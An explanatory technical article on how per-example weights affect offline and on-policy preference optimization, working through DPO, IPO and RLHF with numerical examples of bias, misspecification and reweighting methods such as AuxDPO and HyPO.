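# How per-example weights affect offline and on-policy preference optimization

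## Two ways to train on preferences, and where a weight can enter

Preference optimization is a stage in the training of language models. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer then trains the language model to make similar responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it as one of three kinds of training that follow the initial training on text. The other two are instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model the format of an answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Preference optimization mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

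A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response the judge preferred. The preferred response is called chosen and the other rejected. The standard recipe counts every pair equally, however clear or narrow the preference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the recipe's limitations. Many newer methods attach a per-example weight, a non-negative number that multiplies one example's contribution to the loss or the gradient. They do so because some labels are wrong, some responses come from a model unlike the one in training, or some kinds of prompt are rarer in the data than in use. Such weighting is common throughout machine learning. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) covers its use against shifts between training and test data, noisy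 labels, and unfair treatment of subgroups.

A weight's effect depends on which of the two main training procedures is used. One fits a separate model of the judge's preferences, then trains the language model against it with reinforcement learning. The other trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

### From comparisons to a reward

Both procedures usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of winning a comparison depend on the difference in scores:

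P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

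Real preferences may not fit this formula. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a fit in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. For any three responses, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must sum to zero. Circular preferences violate this condition, but preferences with a consistent order can violate it too. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The formula then requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If judges prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce the data, however large the model is.

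In the first procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to produce these scores. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no prediction. It is small when the reward model gives the chosen response a much higher score and large when the order is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an early recipe in which people ranked four to nine responses per prompt. The recipe used every pair from each ranking, so one prompt could yield up to 36 pairs.

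The reward model then takes the judge's place while the language model trains. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, written π(y|x), because it assigns a probability to each response y given the prompt x. The aim is a high average reward without straying far from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

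Text comes in discrete tokens, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the response. The policy gradient gets around this. The developer samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and moves the parameters along the average of

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The first factor is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward for that prompt. The KL penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is subtracted from the reward. The second factor is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the response more likely. This notation treats the whole response as a single action, as do many implementations, according to the web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

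The baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. It subtracts a constant multiple of ∇ log π(y|x), which averages zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities sum to one. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between two responses with equal probability, and raising the parameter favours the first. Their rewards are 11 and 9, respectively. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of either 5.5 or −4.5, which average 0.5. With a baseline of 10, the estimate is 0.5 for both responses.

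### Training on the pairs directly

RLHF needs a lot of compute and memory. The common algorithm PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates and clips the updates that go too far. Wang and colleagues count four models that it keeps in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a model that predicts rewards. Direct alignment methods do without the reward model and the sampling. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective that RLHF optimizes.

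The derivation rests on the fact that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Some algebra, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out in full, turns the objective for that prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not involve the policy. The second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

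Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. Call what remains, apart from the factor β, the margin:

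h = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Replacing the reward difference in the reward-model loss with βh gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βh). β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] acts as an implicit reward, so the policy is its own reward model. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the policy can represent any distribution over responses, the two procedures have the same best policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) stresses the second condition, which real language models do not meet because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses.

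The margin measures change relative to the reference model, so a large positive margin means that training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can still lose probability, and that the rejected one can remain more probable.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a different weakness, which appears when every label for a pair favours the same response. The Bradley-Terry fit then requires an infinite reward difference, and DPO drives the rejected response's probability toward zero whatever the value of β. This is common because most datasets have one label per pair. Even with three labels, a response preferred 80% of the time would win all three about half the time. The researchers argue that reward models are less affected in practice because regularization keeps them from fitting such extreme differences.

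Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Here τ serves the same role as β, and the loss pulls the margin toward a fixed, finite target. If judges compare two responses many times and the first wins 80% of comparisons, DPO settles where βh equals the log-odds, 1.39, and IPO where τh equals 0.30. At 99% the figures are 4.60 and 0.49. At 100% DPO has no finite solution, and IPO stops at 0.50. In a toy experiment with three responses in strict order of preference, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained with both losses for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on the top-ranked response at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) later showed that DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, belong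 to one family of losses, which differ in the convex function they use.

### The model that wrote the data and the model in the formula

The reference policy appears inside the DPO and IPO losses. The behaviour policy, which is the model or models that generated the responses in the data, is not in the losses, but it determines which pairs appear in the data and how often. The two are easy to confuse because they are sometimes the same model. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO with responses sampled from the reference policy, then add that one would usually rather reuse a public dataset. If the model that generated that dataset is unavailable, they train a substitute reference on the chosen responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use separate symbols for the two policies, but at one point they also call the model that generates the responses the reference policy.

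An example from the paper's appendix shows why the difference matters. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to three responses, but the behaviour policy produces only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between those two but doesn't constrain how much probability the third receives.

Offline and on-policy training also differ in their behaviour policy. Offline training uses responses from a fixed dataset, while on-policy training uses responses from the current policy, the model as it stands at that point in training. The choice between them is independent of the loss. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the IPO loss both ways with the same reference policy, changing only the source of the responses. Direct alignment can therefore be on-policy, although most of it is offline.

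### Bias and variance

Each training step uses a batch to estimate the gradient over all the prompts and responses that matter. An estimator is the rule that turns a sample into an estimate. Its bias is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between individual estimates and their average. The squared bias plus the variance is the mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy.

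Weights can reduce bias but increase variance. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 on every coding prompt and 0 on every chat prompt. Half of its users' prompts are about coding, so its true average reward is 0.5. But only 10% of the evaluation data is about coding, so a plain average will be near 0.1. Giving each coding example a weight of 5, the ratio of 50% to 10%, removes this bias but makes the result depend heavily on how many coding examples happen to be in the sample.

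| Weight on coding examples | Average estimate | Bias | Variance, one example | Mean squared error, 10 examples | Mean squared error, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.81 | 0.121 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.225 | 0.023 |

The full correction is clearly best with 100 examples, but with 10 it is the worst of the three, and the partial correction, a weight of 3, is best despite its bias. Kimura and Hino describe the same pattern in supervised learning, where weighting by the full ratio is unbiased but numerically unstable on small samples, and milder weights are more stable but somewhat biased.

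Variance in the gradient makes individual training steps noisy, but larger batches or smaller steps can average it out. Bias persists however much data the developer adds, and it can lead training to a different end point. Unlike most weights, the baseline in the policy gradient reduces variance without adding bias.

### Four places for a weight

A weight w can multiply a term in either procedure:

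| Where it enters | What it multiplies |
|---|---|
| Pairs, in a direct alignment loss | −log σ(βh) for DPO, or (h − 1/(2τ))² for IPO |
| Pairs, in the reward-model loss | −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) |
| Sampled responses, in the policy gradient | A(x, y) · ∇ log π |
| Prompts, in either procedure | every term that belongs to the prompt |

Weighting a pair has the same effect on the total loss as repeating it, so a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies. Every dataset therefore weights its pairs by how often each appears, even if nobody chose those weights. Gopalan and colleagues write the DPO loss with the number of comparisons of each pair of responses as a multiplier. They show that when the policy cannot represent the true rewards, these counts influence which policy DPO returns.

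Applying the same multiplication to the reward-model loss affects the policy only indirectly. It changes the reward model's fitted scores, and the policy then trains on those scores using responses that may be very different from those in the weighted pairs.

The policy gradient already multiplies each response's ∇ log π by an advantage, which can be negative. Wang and colleagues call everything that multiplies ∇ log π the gradient coefficient, and they compare methods by this coefficient and by how they sample prompts and responses. A per-example weight is one factor in the coefficient, and it can scale an update up or down but never reverse it. The best-known example is the importance ratio, the probability of a response under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

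For prompts, weighting and sampling are interchangeable on average. Drawing coding prompts twice as often has the same expected effect as doubling their weight.

### What the weight depends on

Two weights in the same place can still behave very differently, according to the information that goes into them.

A weight may depend only on the prompt, as when a developer doubles the weight of all coding prompts. This changes how much prompts count relative to each other, but not the relative importance of comparisons within a prompt.

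The weight may depend on the two responses, for instance on their length or on the probability another model assigns them. Such a weight is the same whichever response won, so if judges split 70 to 30 over a pair, the split is still 70 to 30 after weighting.

A weight can also depend on the label. For example, a developer who distrusts long answers might reduce a pair's weight whenever the longer response won. The two possible verdicts on the same pair then count unequally, so the weighted data no longer match the judges' split. The developer may intend this if they believe the labels are wrong in a known direction.

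Finally, a weight may depend on the current policy and so change during training. According to *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) gives more influence to pairs that are more compatible with the current policy, to imitate on-policy training with offline data. WPO treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by shrinking the weights instead of fitting the preferences.

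These categories can overlap. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a small neural network that sets each pair's weight from the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards. Those rewards are computed from the current policy, so the weight depends on the policy. If the difference is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the weight also depends on the label, because swapping the label flips the sign of the difference.

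Where a weight enters and what it depends on together determine whether it changes only the speed and noise of training or also the solution that training reaches. For pairs in an offline loss, this depends on whether the error that the weight multiplies averages to zero for each pair, before weighting, at the right solution.

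## When a weight on pairs changes what an offline loss converges to

Suppose judges compare the same two responses to a prompt many times, and response 1 wins with true probability q. The policy's implicit rewards also imply a probability, p = σ(βh), where h is the margin of response 1 over response 2. Score each verdict as 1 if response 1 wins and 0 if it loses. The residual is the verdict minus p, and its average over many verdicts is q − p. The average gradient of the DPO loss on this pair is

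−(q − p) · β∇h.

Suppose response 1 wins 60% of the time. A policy that predicts 50% has a residual of 0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss. These average 0.1, so training widens the margin. A policy that predicts 60% has residuals of 0.4 and −0.6. These occur 60% and 40% of the time, so they average zero.

### The residual test

Multiplying the pair's loss by a positive weight w that is the same whichever response wins changes the average gradient to −w(q − p) · β∇h. This is still zero when p equals q, because w scales the effects of wins and losses equally. If a single policy predicts the true probability for every pair, every pair's average gradient is zero at that policy for any set of such weights.

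In general, a positive weight doesn't change what the loss converges to if the residual it multiplies averages to zero for each pair at the right solution. If the residuals cancel only across the whole dataset, with positive ones on some pairs offsetting negative ones on others, changing the weights stops them from cancelling.

The loss itself shows that the right solution is a minimum and not just a point with zero gradient. The average DPO loss on a pair splits into two parts:

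H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The first part, the entropy H(q), measures how unpredictable the judges are and does not depend on the policy. The second part is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. So if a policy matches q on every pair, it minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights, and any other minimizer also matches q on every pair. Wills and colleagues likewise state that, for predictors of any form, the average logistic loss is smallest only at the true log-odds.

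*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) assumes realizability, which it defines to mean that one policy in the class minimizes the expected loss separately for every prompt and pair of responses. The best policy then does not depend on how often each prompt or response appears in the data.

Weights still affect how much data is needed to get close to that policy. In the realizable case, the unweighted DPO loss is an ordinary negative log-likelihood, so equal weights give the lowest variance in large samples. If half the pairs have a weight of 3 and half a weight of 1, and both halves are equally informative, the variance of the fitted parameters is 25% higher than with equal weights. Unlike a positive weight, a weight of zero removes the pair and any information that only that pair supplied.

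Whether a dataset passes the test also depends on the loss. For IPO, each observed outcome gives a target of plus or minus 1/(2τ), and the average residual is zero when τh = q − 1/2, where q is the winning probability. One policy can satisfy this for every pair only if q − 1/2, rather than the log-odds of q, is a difference between scores. Agarwal and colleagues give the corresponding preference model, in which the winning probability is 0.5 plus half the difference in rewards.

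If three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0 and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, response 2 beats response 1 in 73% of comparisons, response 1 beats response 3 in 73%, and response 2 beats response 3 in 88%. Under DPO, a policy that can represent any distribution fits all three pairs exactly. Under IPO, the target for τh is 0.231 for each of the first two pairs, which would put response 2 ahead of response 3 by 0.462, but the target for the third pair is 0.381. No policy can meet all three targets, so the policy IPO converges to depends on how the pairs are weighted.

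*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the compromise in closed form when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. IPO sets each response's log(π/π_ref) to 1/τ times its average win rate against sampled opponents, plus a constant. In the three-response example, τh for response 2 over response 1 is 0.231 if the sampler never draws response 3, and close to 0.150 if it almost always draws it. DPO gives a reward difference of 1 in both cases, given enough comparisons to estimate it.

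### Weights that depend on who won

A weight that depends on the label fails the test even when the policy can represent everything. Let the weight be a when response 1 wins and b when it loses. The average weighted residual is now aq(1 − p) − b(1 − q)p, and setting it to zero gives

p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

If the pairs a response wins have weight a and the pairs it loses have weight b, the fitted log-odds of it winning equal the true log-odds plus log(a/b). With a true probability of 0.60 and weights of 2 and 1, the fitted probability converges to 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.75, not to 0.60. For IPO, the same weights move τh from 0.10 to 0.25.

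The effect on the policy can be much larger than these figures suggest. DPO's margin is the fitted log-odds divided by β, so the weights shift the margin by log(a/b)/β. When β is 0.1, weights of 2 and 1 multiply the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Some label-dependent weights have the same effect as changing the reward. Suppose a developer weights each pair by some measure w(y⁺) of the chosen response, such as a quality score. The weight is then w(y₁) when response 1 wins and w(y₂) when response 2 wins, which shifts the log-odds of response 1 winning by log w(y₁) − log w(y₂). Adding log w(y) to every response's reward would produce exactly the same shift. The policy therefore converges to the optimum for a different reward, even if the developer meant only to emphasize the better examples.

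Other weights produce preferences that no reward can explain. Suppose the developer who distrusts long answers halves a pair's weight whenever the longer response won. The log-odds of the longer response then fall by log 2 in every comparison, whether it is longer by one word or by a thousand. For three responses of increasing length, Bradley-Terry requires the log-odds of the longest over the shortest to equal the log-odds of the longest over the middle one plus those of the middle one over the shortest. The weighting lowers that sum by 2 log 2 but lowers the log-odds of the longest over the shortest by only log 2, so data that followed Bradley-Terry before weighting don't follow it afterwards. The weighting also turns a judge's 60% preference for a longer response into a 43% preference, so the shorter response is now preferred.

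If the labels are biased, though, the unweighted residual does not average to zero at the right solution. A suitable label-dependent weight can make it average to zero there.

Weights that depend on the current policy pass the test if they do not use the label and the developer treats them as constants when computing the gradient. If the developer also differentiates the weight, the gradient gains a term equal to the loss times ∇w. Unlike the residual, the loss does not average to zero at the right solution. For the 60% pair, the average loss is 0.673 even when the model correctly predicts 60%.

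### When no policy fits every pair

The test can also fail with weights that do not depend on the label, if no available policy makes every pair's residual average to zero. This happens when the preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, which a larger model cannot fix, or when the policy class is too small.

For the first kind, Chen and colleagues study a policy that can represent any distribution over a finite set of responses, trained with DPO on pairs drawn independently from a sampling distribution that covers all of them. They prove that the solution is the same for every such sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Otherwise, collecting more comparisons does not remove the policy's dependence on the sampling distribution.

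Sampling can even change which response ranks first. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. DPO and IPO both raise responses, relative to the reference, in order of their average win rates against sampled opponents, so B's large lead over C matters more when C is sampled more often. With a uniform reference, A ranks first if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses. B ranks first if C makes up more than a quarter, as it does under equal sampling, even though A beats both B and C head to head. For IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that, for some consistently ordered preferences, the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last.

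Such reversals cannot happen if preferences grow stronger with distance in the ranking, at least when the policy can represent any distribution. This means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A is preferred to C at least as strongly as A is to B and B is to C. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. Sampling can still change how far apart the responses end up.

The second kind of failure, too small a policy class, is the subject of Gopalan and colleagues. They assume the best possible data: unlimited comparisons, with preferences that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Let n be the number of comparisons of a given pair. Their first result follows from the split of the loss into entropy and KL. The implicit reward that DPO learns is the one, among those the policy class can express, that minimizes

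the sum over pairs of n · KL(q ‖ p).

DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards. It returns the nearest reward in that set, with distance measured by KL and each pair weighted by its count. If the true reward is in the set, the distance is zero and the counts don't affect the result. Otherwise, changing the counts or the weights changes how distance is measured, which can change the reward DPO returns.

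### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how much damage this can do with a policy that has a single parameter t. It is the same set of responses as before, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, but now the policy assigns them probabilities proportional to

exp(t), exp(−t) and 1.

At t = 0, the reference policy, each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Lowering t moves probability toward response 2, the best one, so it is the right change. Raising t moves probability toward response 1. Changing t cannot raise the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 together at the expense of response 3.

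The implicit reward differences are 2βt between responses 1 and 2, βt between 1 and 3, and −βt between 2 and 3. At the start, all three are zero, so the policy predicts 50% for every pair. The last column below is each pair's average residual times the coefficient of t in its reward difference, without the common factor β. Negative values push t down.

| Pair | True chance the first wins | Average residual at t = 0 | Effect of t on the difference | Contribution |
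|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.269 | −0.231 | 2 | −0.462 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.881 | 0.381 | −1 | −0.381 |

Two of the pairs push t down. The pair of responses 1 and 3 pushes it up, because response 1 is better than response 3 and raising t is the only way this policy can represent that. Raising t also makes response 2 less likely.

With equal weights the contributions sum to −0.612, so t falls. If the pair of 1 and 3 has weight w and the others have weight 1, the sum is 0.231w − 0.843, which is zero at w ≈ 3.65. The DPO loss is convex in t, so the sign of the gradient at the start determines the sign of the final solution. DPO therefore leaves the policy unchanged at that weight and moves it the wrong way at any larger weight.

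The next table gives the solutions for β = 1. The rows for weights 1 and 10 are the two cases in the paper. Gopalan and colleagues use 10 comparisons of each pair for weight 1. For weight 10, they use 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 1 and 3.

| Weight on the pair of 1 and 3 | t | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
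| 0 | −0.79 | 0.12, 0.60, 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 3.65 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.845 |

At a weight of 10, the best response has become the least likely, and the policy is worse than before training. This happens even though the labels follow the true rewards, the results are exact minimizers of the average loss, and the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. Bad labels, too little data, a poor optimizer and poor coverage are therefore not the cause. For other values of β, t is the table's value divided by β, and its sign changes at the same weight.

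IPO fails in the same direction but moves less. It reaches t = 0.10 with an average reward of 0.969 on the unbalanced counts, and t = −0.10 with an average reward of 1.03 on the balanced counts.

This policy is deliberately tiny. A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible, but it shares those parameters across prompts, so fitting one pair can change its prediction for another, even one from a different task. The example shows what can go wrong when such conflicts remain at the end of training, but not how often they remain in practice.

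### The same policy with a separate reward model

Suppose the two-stage procedure uses the same unbalanced data, with a reward model that can assign any score to each response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model is also a KL projection, weighted by how often the data compare each pair. But here the model can represent the true rewards, so it recovers 1, 2 and 0, up to a shared constant, for any positive weights.

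The policy then trains on those rewards using its own responses. At t = 0 the advantages are 0, 1 and −1, and the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to t are 1, −1 and 0. The average product of advantage and derivative is −1/3, so the first policy-gradient step lowers t, as it should. The KL penalty has zero gradient at the reference policy, so it doesn't affect this step. The calculation doesn't use the number of comparisons for each pair.

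With exact rewards, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective has at least as high an average reward as the reference policy. The reference has zero KL penalty, so its objective value equals its average reward. The optimum's objective value is at least as high, and it equals the optimum's average reward minus a penalty of zero or more, so the optimum's average reward must also be at least as high. This argument holds for any policy class, however small, that contains the reference.

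The advantage depends on two conditions. First, the reward model must be expressive enough to represent the true rewards. Otherwise, its fit is a compromise that depends on the weights, and the policy inherits that compromise. Second, the comparisons must connect all the responses, directly or through a chain. If judges only compared responses 1 and 3, the data would contain no information about response 2.

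Variance is also a problem. With 5, 5 and 50 comparisons, the data contain little information about response 2, and the fitted reward model ranks it below response 1 about one time in ten. When that happens, the first policy-gradient step moves the policy in the wrong direction. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions makes this error very unlikely. Under DPO, the extra data would only make the policy converge more reliably to t = 0.40.

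*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a reward model is more likely than a policy of equal size to be able to represent the correct solution. A reward model only has to approximate the score of a complete response. DPO's policy has a harder target, because it has to capture a value for each token that mixes the reward with the behaviour of the reference model. The paper also covers the opposite case, in which a strong policy trains on a weak reward model and the two-stage procedure does worse.

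Gopalan and colleagues extend the comparison beyond the three-response example with a local analysis, which assumes that β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. Log-probabilities are then approximately linear in the parameters and the KL penalty is approximately quadratic, so the two-stage solution is a single natural-gradient step (a gradient step rescaled by how strongly each parameter affects the policy's distribution) with length proportional to 1/β. In the example, this gives t = −1/(2β). At β = 5, the formula gives −0.10, close to the exact optimum of −0.11. At β = 1, it gives −0.50, but the exact optimum is about −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42. The formula gets the direction right in both cases but is inaccurate about the distance when the penalty is weak.

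The contrast between the two routes also suggests which pair weights would bring DPO closer to the two-stage solution. The gradient of the KL-regularized objective is proportional to an average, over pairs drawn from the current policy, of

(true reward difference − implicit reward difference) · ∇h.

DPO has q − p in place of the bracket. When the two probabilities are close, q − p is approximately p(1 − p) times the bracket, so drawing pairs from the current policy and weighting each by 1/[p(1 − p)] recovers the right gradient to first order. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) makes this correction mainly through sampling. For some pairs, it draws one response from a version of the current policy tilted toward the policy's implicit reward and the other from a version tilted away from that reward. It draws the remaining pairs from the current policy and adds a weight on each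 prompt. Together, these steps are equivalent to the weight above. In the three-response example, every p is 0.5 at the start and every pair is equally likely, so the scheme gives balanced counts and DPO moves in the right direction.

Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a separate reward model in place of human judges. In iterative DPO, where the developer collects new pairs after each round, this version cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40%. But the correction is only approximate. In a misspecified class, some residuals stay large even at the best policy, so the first-order argument no longer guarantees that training converges to the right point. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* finds that a strict gap between DPO and the two-stage procedure can remain even with this sampler.

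### Making the weights harmless again

Gopalan and colleagues propose a different remedy, AuxDPO, which enlarges the set of rewards that the loss can fit without changing the counts. It adds a trainable offset δ to each response's implicit reward during training. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the preferences and leave the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change the policy gradient at the reference policy. These offsets can absorb the part of the true reward that cannot affect the policy, at least locally.

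In the three-response example, this restriction means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same offset, while response 3 can have a different one. The offsets then cancel in the comparison of 1 and 2, so 2βt must equal the true difference of −1, and t = −1/(2β). Setting the shared offset 1.5 above that of response 3 fits the other two pairs exactly. Every pair's residual then averages to zero at the solution, so the loss passes the test and the counts no longer affect the result. In the paper's simulations, AuxDPO reaches t = −0.50 and an average reward of about 1.20 with both the balanced and the unbalanced counts. This is the local two-stage solution for β = 1, so it also falls short of the exact optimum.

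The method is harder to apply to a full language model because, with billions of parameters and far fewer examples, the restriction may force every offset to be zero. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the restriction with a penalty computed separately on each batch, and they add a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. The guarantee for the idealized version doesn't automatically apply to this one.

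AuxDPO still outperformed DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The experiments used three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2, and each model was trained either on part of the same benchmark or on a different dataset, UltraFeedback. On answers that the 8-billion-parameter model generated itself, training on UltraFeedback raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

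These gains don't prove that misspecification was the cause, since the offsets also change the training in other ways. The researchers got more direct evidence by training only part of each model. AuxDPO's advantage was significant when they trained just the last layer or a small adapter, which should restrict the policy class most. They did not vary the pair counts in any of the language-model experiments, so the sensitivity to weights that motivated the method is supported by a proof and a three-response demonstration, but they have not measured it at scale.

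## The weights DPO already applies, and why added weights fade during training

The results so far describe where training would end if it ran long enough, but most preference training stops well before that. Before then, an added weight's effect also depends on a factor that is already in the DPO gradient and changes as the policy learns.

### The factor inside the DPO gradient

Write m = βh for the margin multiplied by β, so that the DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the chain rule gives the gradient

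−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)].

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the residual for the recorded label. It is 0.88 when m is −2, 0.50 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly and almost none to pairs that they already rank correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

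An added weight w multiplies the built-in factor, so the pair's total weight is w · σ(−m). A pair with an added weight of 10 and m = 5 has a total weight of 0.07, less than the 0.50 of an unweighted pair at m = 0.

The factor shrinks sooner when β is larger. If training has widened a pair's margin h by 20, the factor is 0.45 when β is 0.01 and 0.12 when β is 0.1.

### How the reference policy sets the factor

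The margin h is the policy's log-ratio, log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)], minus the same log-ratio for the reference policy. Training usually starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, so the factor is initially 0.5 for every pair. After that, the factor depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, even if the reference ranked the pair incorrectly.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1. The reference's log-ratio is −3 and the policy's is −1, so the policy still gives the chosen response only about a third of the rejected one's probability. But m is already 2, so the factor has fallen to 0.12, whereas it would be 0.73 without the reference term. Reference models often give the rejected response the higher probability. On the UltraFeedback dataset, even the strongest of three reference models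 did so in about 45% of pairs.

Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference's log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative. In a run with otherwise identical settings, the HyPO policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. The change keeps the factor large, but it also shifts where the policy settles, because whether the log-ratio is negative depends on which response won. Suppose the reference's log-ratio for response 1 over response 2 is −3, β is 1 and judges split evenly. DPO leaves the policy's log-ratio at −3. HyPO treats the reference as neutral when response 1 wins but not when response 2 wins, so the policy settles at −1.5. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify label noise when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

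The factor shrinks even without a reference policy. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that SimPO, which uses none, still has a sigmoid factor in its gradient that shrinks as SimPO's own margins grow.

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference to control the factor. It first trains the initial policy with DPO or SimPO, then trains the same initial policy again on the same pairs with DPO, using the model from the first run as the reference. The factors no longer all start at 0.5, and the second run emphasizes pairs that the first run learned. If the first run widened a pair's log-ratio by 10 and β is 0.1, the second run starts with m = −1 and a factor of 0.73. If the first run narrowed it by 10, the factor starts at 0.27.

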